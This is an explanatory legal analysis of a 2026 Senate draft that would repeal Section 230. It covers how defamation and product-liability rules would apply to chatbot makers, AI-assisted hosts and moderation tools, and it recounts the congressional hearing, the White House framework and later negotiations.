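Plaintiffs would still have to prove duty and causation. In *Vesely v. Armslist* (2014), a federal appeals court in Chicago rejected a suit against a website where a murderer had found the gun he used. The court held, without relying on Section 230, that the site had no duty to protect the victim from him. Law360 reported that OpenAI has made a similar argument in the Florida State University case, and repeal would not remove that argument either.

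### Strict liability for a damaged reputation

Title VII of Blackburn's draft combines strict liability with a definition of harm that includes "financial or reputational injury". Together, they appear to let someone recover damages for a harmful falsehood without showing that anyone was at fault, which the Supreme Court has mostly ruled out.

A public figure such as Starbuck would have to prove actual malice in a defamation suit regardless of what Title VII provides. Suing for emotional distress instead wouldn't avoid that requirement, because the Supreme Court applied it to such a claim in *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988).

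The dentist whom a chatbot falsely accuses of insurance fraud is a private person. Under *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), states may set their own standard for libel of private people, as long as they require some fault. The false claim that she was sentenced to prison would probably count as a matter of public concern, so she would need to prove at least negligence.

Strict liability has a better chance where both the person and the subject are private. In *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), a credit agency wrongly told five subscribers that a building contractor was bankrupt. The Court let the contractor recover presumed and punitive damages without proving actual malice, because the report didn't concern a public matter. It left open whether the contractor had to prove any fault. A chatbot's false statement to one user that her neighbor is bankrupt looks much like that report.

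A plaintiff might try to escape the fault rules by arguing that a chatbot's output isn't speech. That argument would be hard to reconcile with a claim that the output contained a false statement that readers believed. In Starbuck's case, Adams said the actual malice rule applies regardless of which state's law governs. Google had assumed for its motion that AI output "can be defamatory", so she didn't have to rule on whether it can.

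Courts could preserve most of Title VII by reading the constitutional fault rules into it. The draft also has a severability section, meant to keep the rest of the law in force if a court strikes down part of it. Strict liability could still cover reputational harm that doesn't come from a false statement, for example if a defective AI agent emailed a woman's medical records to her whole office. The dentist's safer route is Title VII's claim for careless design. That claim is an imperfect fit because carelessness in libel law is about the truth of a particular statement, while the design claim is about a system that produces millions of them.

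### Six defendants before and after

The table compares the companies' positions under Section 230 today with what a plaintiff would have to prove if it were repealed. It leaves out the new claims in the draft's other titles.

| Defendant | Protection now | How secure | What a plaintiff would still have to prove after repeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker of a stand-alone chatbot | Possibly some for quotations and accurate summaries; probably none for inventions | Weak and untested | Falsity and fault for libel; a defect or carelessness, and causation, for injury |
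| Service hosting personas written by users | Good for the users' descriptions; doubtful for the model's replies | Mixed | Knowledge of a harmful description, or the company's own part in a harmful reply |
| Search engine with AI summaries | Strong for links and snippets; doubtful for summaries that add something | Secure for links only | Knowledge that a linked page was defamatory; fault for a false summary |
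| Social network where users post AI-made fakes | Strong against most state claims if the fake came from elsewhere; weak if its own tool made it | Fairly secure as a host | A recognized legal wrong, and usually that the network knew of the fake |
| Site hosting open-weight models | Probably good for files that others upload | Untested | A duty to the victim, and a causal link through whoever ran the model |
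| Forum that moderates with AI | Strong for posts it leaves up and posts it removes | The most secure of the six | Knowledge of a defamatory post; for a removal, a broken contract or other legal right |

Lawyers disagree about how weak a chatbot maker's protection under Section 230 is now. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a discussion of Starbuck's case featuring Volokh, says Section 230 offers no protection for AI-generated content. The American Action Forum's *Section 230 in the Era of Generative AI* calls the law unclear. Repeal would matter most when a chatbot accurately repeats someone else's falsehood. For example, if it quoted a false bad review of a plumber, the plumber could sue the maker, which would have to argue that it had no reason to doubt the review. The maker could also call the chatbot's answers its own speech, since it would no longer have a Section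 230 defense to undermine.

Suppose a user of an AI persona service creates a character named after a real teacher and describes her as a child abuser. Section 230 should protect the company if the teacher sues. After repeal, she could send the company a complaint and sue if it left the page up. Repeal would change less if a "blunt doctor" persona told a patient with epilepsy to throw away his pills, because the company's model wrote that advice. The company could still blame the user who designed the character, but it would have to argue causation, probably after discovery.

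Repeal would increase a search engine's legal exposure more for links than for AI summaries. If an AI summary falsely calls a restaurant owner a convicted tax evader, he probably has a claim against the search company today. If the search engine only linked to a blog that made the same accusation, Section 230 would defeat his claim against the company. After repeal, anyone unhappy with a search result could send a notice, and the company would have to decide whether to remove the link or defend a page it didn't write. It could argue that a complaint alone doesn't show that the page is false.

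If a social network user posts a fake nude of a colleague, made with another company's tool, repeal would let her sue the network under state law. The added exposure would be limited, because the TAKE IT DOWN Act already requires the network to remove the image on request, and Section 230 wouldn't block her claim under Title XII even without repeal. Repeal would matter more for AI-written lies and crude fakes, which Title XII doesn't cover.

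Repeal would also end the distinction that Judge Seeborg drew between Meta's two advertising cases. Without Section 230, Meta would have needed another ground for dismissal in *Suddeth*, even though nobody in that case alleged that its AI had helped write the advertisements.

A site that hosts open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, can argue that the files are third-party content, like any other upload. A plaintiff would answer that a model is a product. In 2020 a California appeals court held that Amazon could be strictly liable for a laptop battery that another company sold through its site, and that Section 230 did not protect Amazon because the claim concerned its own role in the sale. A site that gives files away is less like a seller than Amazon is, but the draft's Title VII treats AI systems as products, which would strengthen the comparison.

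The claims Title VII creates would mostly not apply to a site that only stores model files, because storing a model is neither using nor operating it. A site that also runs the models on its own computers for visitors is probably a deployer, and could then have to answer for an anonymous uploader whom the court can't reach. Even a site that only stores files might face claims under state product liability law, which can extend to distributors.

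Title XII's rule on tools designed to copy specific people fits these sites closely, because it would cover a model that a user had adapted to imitate one actress. After a valid notice, the host would have to remove the model to keep its protection. The duty to catch later copies applies to works containing a replica and doesn't appear to cover the tool itself, so the actress might have to send another notice each time someone uploaded the model again.

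Complaints to a hosting site would work badly as notice for general-purpose models. The site can read a post that someone complains about, but it can't check everything a model might generate. A complaint that an image model can produce fake nudes might also be true of many other models on the site. After repeal, a cautious site might refuse models without built-in safeguards or require uploaders to identify themselves, even if it would eventually win in court.

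Suppose the gardening forum's AI moderator flags the false post about the nursery as possibly defamatory, and a volunteer leaves it up. Today the nursery's suit against the forum fails. After repeal, the moderator's log could help the nursery show that the forum had reason to know the post was defamatory. The forum could reply that the software also flags many truthful posts. AI could also raise the standard that courts expect, because Prodigy's argument that nobody could read 60,000 posts a day is less persuasive when software can read them.

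If the moderator deletes a post by mistake, its author could sue, but usually only for breach of terms the forum itself wrote. Section 230(c)(2) protects against such suits, but, as Goldman explains, plaintiffs can often avoid early dismissal by alleging bad faith. Losing (c)(1) would probably hurt the forum more than losing (c)(2). Companies that sell moderation software would lose the separate clause that protects filtering tools and could face suits from people whose posts their software blocks.

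The forum would also have a First Amendment right to choose what it publishes. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated content moderation as expression in at least some circumstances. But Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned in a separate opinion whether this would still apply if a platform left the decisions to an AI tool. A forum that writes detailed rules and has people review the difficult cases would have a stronger First Amendment claim than one that leaves every decision to software.

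### Whether hosts have more to lose than chatbot makers

Repeal would matter more to hosts than to chatbot makers, and the best evidence is how the two groups fare in court now. Snap, Verizon and Apple used Section 230 to end the Delaware guardian's case without discovery, while chatbot makers have defended most of their cases on other grounds. AI also gives hosts more to police, because one user can make hundreds of fakes in an afternoon and each could bring a complaint. Small hosts would be most at risk, since a single long case could bankrupt them.

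Repeal could still matter to chatbot makers, who have some chance of winning under Section 230 because no appeals court has ruled on chatbot output. Goldman calculates that even a 5% chance of defeating a $100 million claim is worth $5 million, and one ruling in the combined ChatGPT cases could affect many families at once. Makers of chatbots that search the web and quote what they find also have a more plausible Section 230 defense than makers of chatbots that answer from training alone. After repeal, hosts could still argue that they neither wrote the harmful words nor knew about them, but a chatbot maker can't easily argue that it didn't write them.

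Repeal itself would still hurt hosts more than AI developers, because hosts would lose a defense that works. The rest of the draft would burden developers more, since Title VII would create new claims against them and spare most sites that only host other people's material. Google, Meta and X are both hosts and developers, so the effect of repeal on them would depend on whether a claim concerned a user's post or their own software's output.

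## The arguments over repeal and what became of the draft

Blackburn does not appear to have introduced her draft by early December 2026. In the months after its release, lawmakers negotiated other AI proposals, some of which included parts of her draft, but apparently not the repeal of Section 230. The repeal had met resistance from the start. On the day she released the draft, even a lawyer for families suing technology companies told a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on Section 230 that he did not favor repeal.

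### The hearing on March 18

The Senate Commerce Committee's *Liability or Deniability* (2026) hearing marked Section 230's thirtieth anniversary. Ted Cruz, the committee's chair, had once called for total repeal, according to *Transcript*, Lima-Strong's (2026) record of the hearing for Tech Policy Press. He now feared that repeal would make platforms behave worse and censor more to protect themselves from lawsuits.

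Brian Schatz of Hawaii, who led the Democratic side, thought it "preposterous" to treat Section 230 as beyond amendment, but he promoted his own bill to amend the law rather than repeal it. Roll Call's *Online liability shield still a lightning rod after 30 years* (2026) and Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Lawmakers Appear Opposed to Full Section 230 Repeal* (2026) both reported that the senators mostly wanted something narrower than repeal.

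Blackburn, who spoke last, was the exception. She said she had come to support repeal because "Big Tech has proven they are incapable of regulating or policing themselves", and compared the companies to a misbehaving child. She then announced her AI draft without mentioning that it contained the repeal she had just defended.

The senators who wanted to amend Section 230 disagreed about what was wrong with it. Cruz and Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, wanted platforms to remove less speech. Schmitt's bill would remove Section 230 protection from platforms that censor political speech after communicating with the government. Schatz wanted platforms to do more about harassment, fraud and harm to children. Nadine Farid Johnson of the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech group at Columbia University, proposed protecting the largest platforms only if they met standards for privacy,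 transparency and letting users move to competitors.

### Accountability and the two-year deadline

Supporters of repeal argue that technology companies should have to defend their conduct in court like anybody else. Senator Lindsey Graham said it is "past time" for people harmed by social media companies "to have their day in court" (Office of Senator Lindsey Graham, 2025). At the hearing, Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat and cosponsor of Graham's bill, compared the platforms to a washing machine maker, which would be sued if its machine exploded and would then fix it.

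Matthew Bergman, whose Social Media Victims Law Center represents many of the families, gave the committee the example of a 12-year-old girl whom Snapchat's friend recommendations had connected with a man who went on to rape her. Her lawyers argued that Snapchat's design had failed to protect her, but the judge dismissed the case. Bergman recalled the judge saying, "It's offensive to our conscience, but I have to do it."

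Bergman told the senators, "I don't favor the repeal", though that account makes it hard to conclude that the law works as it should. He wanted Congress to keep the protection for publishing other people's content and let claims about product design proceed. His firm had just finished the Los Angeles trial over social media addiction and was waiting for the verdict. It had obtained internal company documents in that case because the judge ruled that Section 230 did not bar some of the claims.

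The jury ruled for his client a week later. Durbin renewed his call for a sunset in response, as MLex's *US Sen. Durbin calls to end Section 230* (2026) reported. The verdict supports his view that juries will hold platforms responsible when they get the chance, although the plaintiff won without a repeal. Repeal would have helped the girl in the Snapchat case, but a narrower amendment on design claims might have helped her too.

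The sponsors also argue that a sunset, in Durbin's words, "will force Big Tech to come to the table". On this view, Congress doesn't need to know what should replace Section 230 before voting to end it, because negotiations under the deadline would settle that.

A deadline puts the most pressure on those who would lose the most when it passes. Daphne Keller, a former Google lawyer now at Stanford Law School, told the committee that the largest companies could survive years of legal uncertainty but their smaller rivals could not. If she is right, a company such as Meta could afford to hold out for a better deal, while the gardening forum would have the most at stake and no lobbyist to represent it. The deadline would still threaten Meta, which faces thousands of lawsuits and has fought hard to keep its Section 230 defense.

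Congress would also have to agree on a replacement. It last changed Section 230 in 2018, and Lima-Strong saw little or no sign of consensus at the hearing on how to change it again. A replacement would need support from senators who think platforms delete too much and from senators who think they delete too little. If those groups couldn't agree within two years, full repeal would take effect, even though most senators at the hearing didn't want it.

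### Deleted speech and smaller competitors

Opponents of repeal predict that platforms would remove a great deal of lawful speech. NetChoice, a trade group for large internet companies, called Section 230 "a critical legal firewall that prevents the weaponization of liability". In her written testimony, *Statement of Daphne Keller* (2026), Keller called for realism about the law's value and the harms that would follow without it.

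Farid Johnson's best evidence came from laws that already make platforms respond to complaints. Under American copyright law and the European Union's Digital Services Act, she said, platforms receive huge numbers of false complaints about legal speech, some from governments and some from businesses trying to hurt competitors. Platforms often comply because resisting is expensive. She expected the same to happen with libel complaints, and thought platforms would delete accusations that later turned out to be true.

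Bergman replied that the First Amendment had protected speech for more than two centuries before Section 230, and that courts know how to separate protected speech from unprotected speech. He may well be right about what courts would decide. But Keller argued that most disputes would never reach a court, because a platform has little reason to pay for a long case over a stranger's post. Experience with copyright complaints supports her, although copyright law differs from libel law and how much platforms delete could differ too.

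Keller also doubted that repeal would make the internet much safer. Much of the material that worries parents, including many posts that promote eating disorders, is legal, and repealing Section 230 wouldn't require anyone to take it down. Platforms now remove a lot of it under their own rules. Without Section 230, she said, a platform that moderated at all would have reason to "purge anything remotely risky", and the alternative would be to leave everything up. Leaving everything up seems less likely, since advertisers and most users would avoid an unmoderated site. Bergman responded to the point about legal content by saying that his cases concern features such as endless scrolling, which he says keep children hooked whatever they are watching.

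Repeal would also give state law more influence over what people can read online. Tammy Baldwin, a Wisconsin Democrat, asked about access to information on subjects such as abortion. Keller answered that Section 230 is essential to that access, and that without it someone could easily use Texas law to sue a platform because a young woman had used it to research abortion.

Cruz and Blackburn both complain that platforms censor conservatives, but they disagree about what repeal would do. Blackburn has cited that censorship as a reason to end Section 230, while Cruz expects repeal to make it worse. He is probably right, because a user whose post is removed seldom has as strong a legal claim as a person defamed by a post.

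Jacky Rosen, a Nevada Democrat, worried that eliminating Section 230 could endanger the way sites such as Wikipedia and Reddit work, with volunteers doing much of the moderating. Farid Johnson's proposal would address that worry by placing new conditions only on the largest platforms, whereas Title III of Blackburn's draft would treat all platforms the same.

### How much of the dispute concerns AI

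Nearly all of these arguments concern what users post. Three of the four witnesses said that Section 230 does not cover what a generative AI system writes. They were Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and thinks the law was a mistake, and Keller and Farid Johnson, who want to keep it.

Carson said that the user supplies a prompt, but the company designs the model, chooses its training data and decides how to release it, so the "resulting output is not third-party content". He wanted Congress to write this into law before lower courts decided otherwise. Keller added that people harmed by AI output could already sue under ordinary tort law, which can adapt to new technology more easily than a statute.

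If these witnesses are right, Congress doesn't need to repeal Section 230 to let people sue over a chatbot's answers. A sentence confirming that the law doesn't cover those answers would be enough, and the gardening forum would keep its protection.

The best AI-related argument for going further came when Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, asked about Elon Musk using Grok to put someone's face on a naked body. Carson condemned it but said Musk "probably has some 230 immunity for that" and would certainly claim it because he owns both Grok and X. Even a witness who thinks the law excludes AI output saw a possible defense when the same company makes and hosts an image. Repeal would remove that defense, but so would an exemption limited to AI, such as the one Hawley and Blumenthal proposed in 2023.

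Carson's main concern about AI, in *Testimony of Brad R. Carson* (2026), was that Congress would repeat the mistakes of Section 230 by overriding state AI laws before it understood the technology. He called Section 230 a "Meta law", meaning one that settles who governs an industry and not how. His comparison is an argument against giving AI companies new protection, whether or not Congress repeals Section 230.

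Libertarian critics have said more about AI developers than about hosts. Brown (2025), in *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is Every Bit As Bad*, attacked Blackburn's December plan and quoted Mike Masnick of Techdirt, who predicted that under its duty of care, lawyers would sue whenever something bad happened to a person who had used an AI tool. He wrote that this would leave "just a few giant companies providing AI", because nobody else could afford the lawsuits.

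That objection was to new liability, not to repeal, which the December plan didn't include. It fits Title VII of the March draft, which let private individuals sue, better than Title I's duty of care, which didn't. Masnick's worry about cost under Title VII is serious for small developers.

Bergman replied to such objections that every other company in America already owes a duty of reasonable care. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, added that lawsuits have helped create safety standards and keep them up to date, and he doubted that the government could regulate AI quickly enough. Their argument would be more persuasive when applied to small companies if the draft adjusted its rules to a developer's size or its product's risk.

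### The White House framework

Two days after Blackburn released her draft, the White House published its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a set of recommendations to Congress that doesn't appear to mention Section 230. The law firm Alston & Bird found that Blackburn's draft generally matched the administration's priorities but differed on copyright, developers' liability and repealing Section 230. Lennett (2026), in *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*, thought the repeal's inclusion was perhaps surprising. Trump had publicly pressed Congress to repeal Section 230 about five years earlier.

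The White House framework asks Congress to require features that reduce the risk of self-harm and sexual exploitation for minors who use AI. But it also warns against "ambiguous standards about permissible content, or open-ended liability" that could lead to excessive litigation, according to Roll Call's *White House AI framework calls for preemption of state laws* (2026), which said this seemed to contradict Blackburn's bill. The framework also suggests that parents could vouch for a child's age, while Title V of the draft would make chatbot companies verify it.

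Another recommendation is that states should not "penalize AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models" (quoted by Bonner, Aqua and Tate of the law firm HWG in their *AI & Emerging Technologies Alert*, 2026). The law firm Jenner & Block, in *Takeaways from the White House's Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, thought this could lead to a liability shield like the one for gun manufacturers, which blocks most suits over crimes that other people commit with their guns.

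Like Section 230, such a shield would protect a company from responsibility for what somebody else did, but it would cover different cases. The dentist whom a chatbot falsely accused of fraud could still sue under state law, because no third party did anything unlawful. The colleague whose photograph a man altered with an image generator might lose her state-law claim against the generator's maker, because the man broke the law when he used it.

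She could answer that she was suing over the company's failure to build in a safeguard, not over the man's conduct. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability*, the framework leaves open the question of when a duty to design a product safely becomes liability for what other people do with it. Lawfare noted that existing legal doctrines may expose developers to liability for how others use their models. So the recommendation could take away claims that people have now, depending on how Congress wrote it, while Blackburn's draft would add new ones.

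Blackburn nonetheless presented her draft as a way to turn the president's framework into law. That description fits much of the draft, including the rules on digital replicas and the protections for children, but not the repeal.

### From the April endorsements to the autumn talks

*Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2026), published on April 22, includes statements of support from 23 organizations and individuals, among them music publishers, film studios, parents' groups, conservative activists and AI safety advocates. Only one statement mentions Section 230. Jason Frost of Wired Human, a group concerned with children and technology, said the law "has enabled harms to children and families at scale" since 1996. CreativeFuture, a group for film and television workers, came close to mentioning it, referring to accountability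 that some companies had "skirted for the better part of three decades".

The other supporters praised different parts of the draft. The Copyright Alliance singled out its provisions on AI training, and a mother who had lost a child to online harms welcomed the Kids Online Safety Act. Carson's group endorsed the draft, but his statement was about families, workers and public trust. These endorsements show that Blackburn had assembled a broad coalition, but they are weak evidence of support for repealing Section 230.

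Another plan appeared on June 4, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would block state laws on AI development for three years and, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026), write existing federal AI programs into law. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that the 269-page draft would also require twice-yearly audits of the leading AI companies. None of these provisions concerns Section 230. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, Tech Times reported, and a safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

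Blackburn was meanwhile leading the effort to finish the text of a separate deal. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) relayed an Axios report that the White House was negotiating with senators over a package that would block state AI laws for three years. In exchange, Congress would pass the Kids Online Safety Act, the NO FAKES Act on digital replicas, and age verification rules.

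All three elements had counterparts in her March draft, but the reported terms did not include the repeal. Leaving it out makes political sense, since the White House hadn't asked for repeal and Cruz opposed it. Axios wrote in March that any AI plan would need Cruz's support, and that Blackburn's office had given him a copy of the draft before its release. The NO FAKES Act would also achieve part of what repeal would, since it lets people sue platforms over unauthorized replicas despite Section 230.

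The House took up child safety on its own. In March its Energy and Commerce Committee approved a version of the Kids Online Safety Act without the duty of care, a change Blackburn opposed. By late June Congress was preparing to vote on a larger package, the KIDS Act, which included a revised version. Joe Mullin objected in a post that it would push services to check every user's age (Masnick, Mullin and Gellis, *kosa*). By mid-July the House had passed a bipartisan child safety package, according to *Understanding the Debate Over Online Child Safety* (Miller, 2026). The package regulates how platforms treat minors, and published accounts don't describe a repeal of Section 230.

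In September the Senate's attention moved to the most advanced AI models. Majority Leader John Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were drafting a bill that would require developers to design these models to prevent catastrophic risks, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, based on a Reuters story. The government could block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The senators had not published its text.

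That bill also uses the phrase "duty of care", but for a different purpose than Blackburn's draft. Cruz said the risks he had in mind were biological and nuclear. A duty to prevent such disasters would not help the falsely accused dentist or the boy whose chatbot stopped giving him a crisis line. The talks were also unlikely to lead to repeal, because Cruz, unlike Klobuchar, doesn't support it.

### Whether the repeal is still alive

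Blackburn's office still called the bill a discussion draft on April 22, in the last clear public description of it. The draft faced practical obstacles from the beginning. Roll Call pointed out that several committees could claim a role in considering it, and that most of the bills it combined had not yet come up for amendment and a vote in committee. *Federal TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Aspires to Unify U.S. Tech Strategy* predicted that the draft would be hard to pass, because the repeal and the copyright rules divided Republicans and an election year left little time to win over Democrats.

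Blackburn also spent 2026 running for governor of Tennessee. She would have to leave the Senate if she won in November.

The same repeal is still pending in Graham's Sunset Section 230 Act, S. 3546, from which Blackburn copied it. But Quiver Quantitative's *S. 3546* lists only two actions on the bill, its introduction and its referral to the Commerce Committee the same day. Cruz, who chairs the committee, largely decides which bills it considers. Unless S. 3546 becomes law before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will expire, and a member of the next Congress would have to introduce the repeal again.
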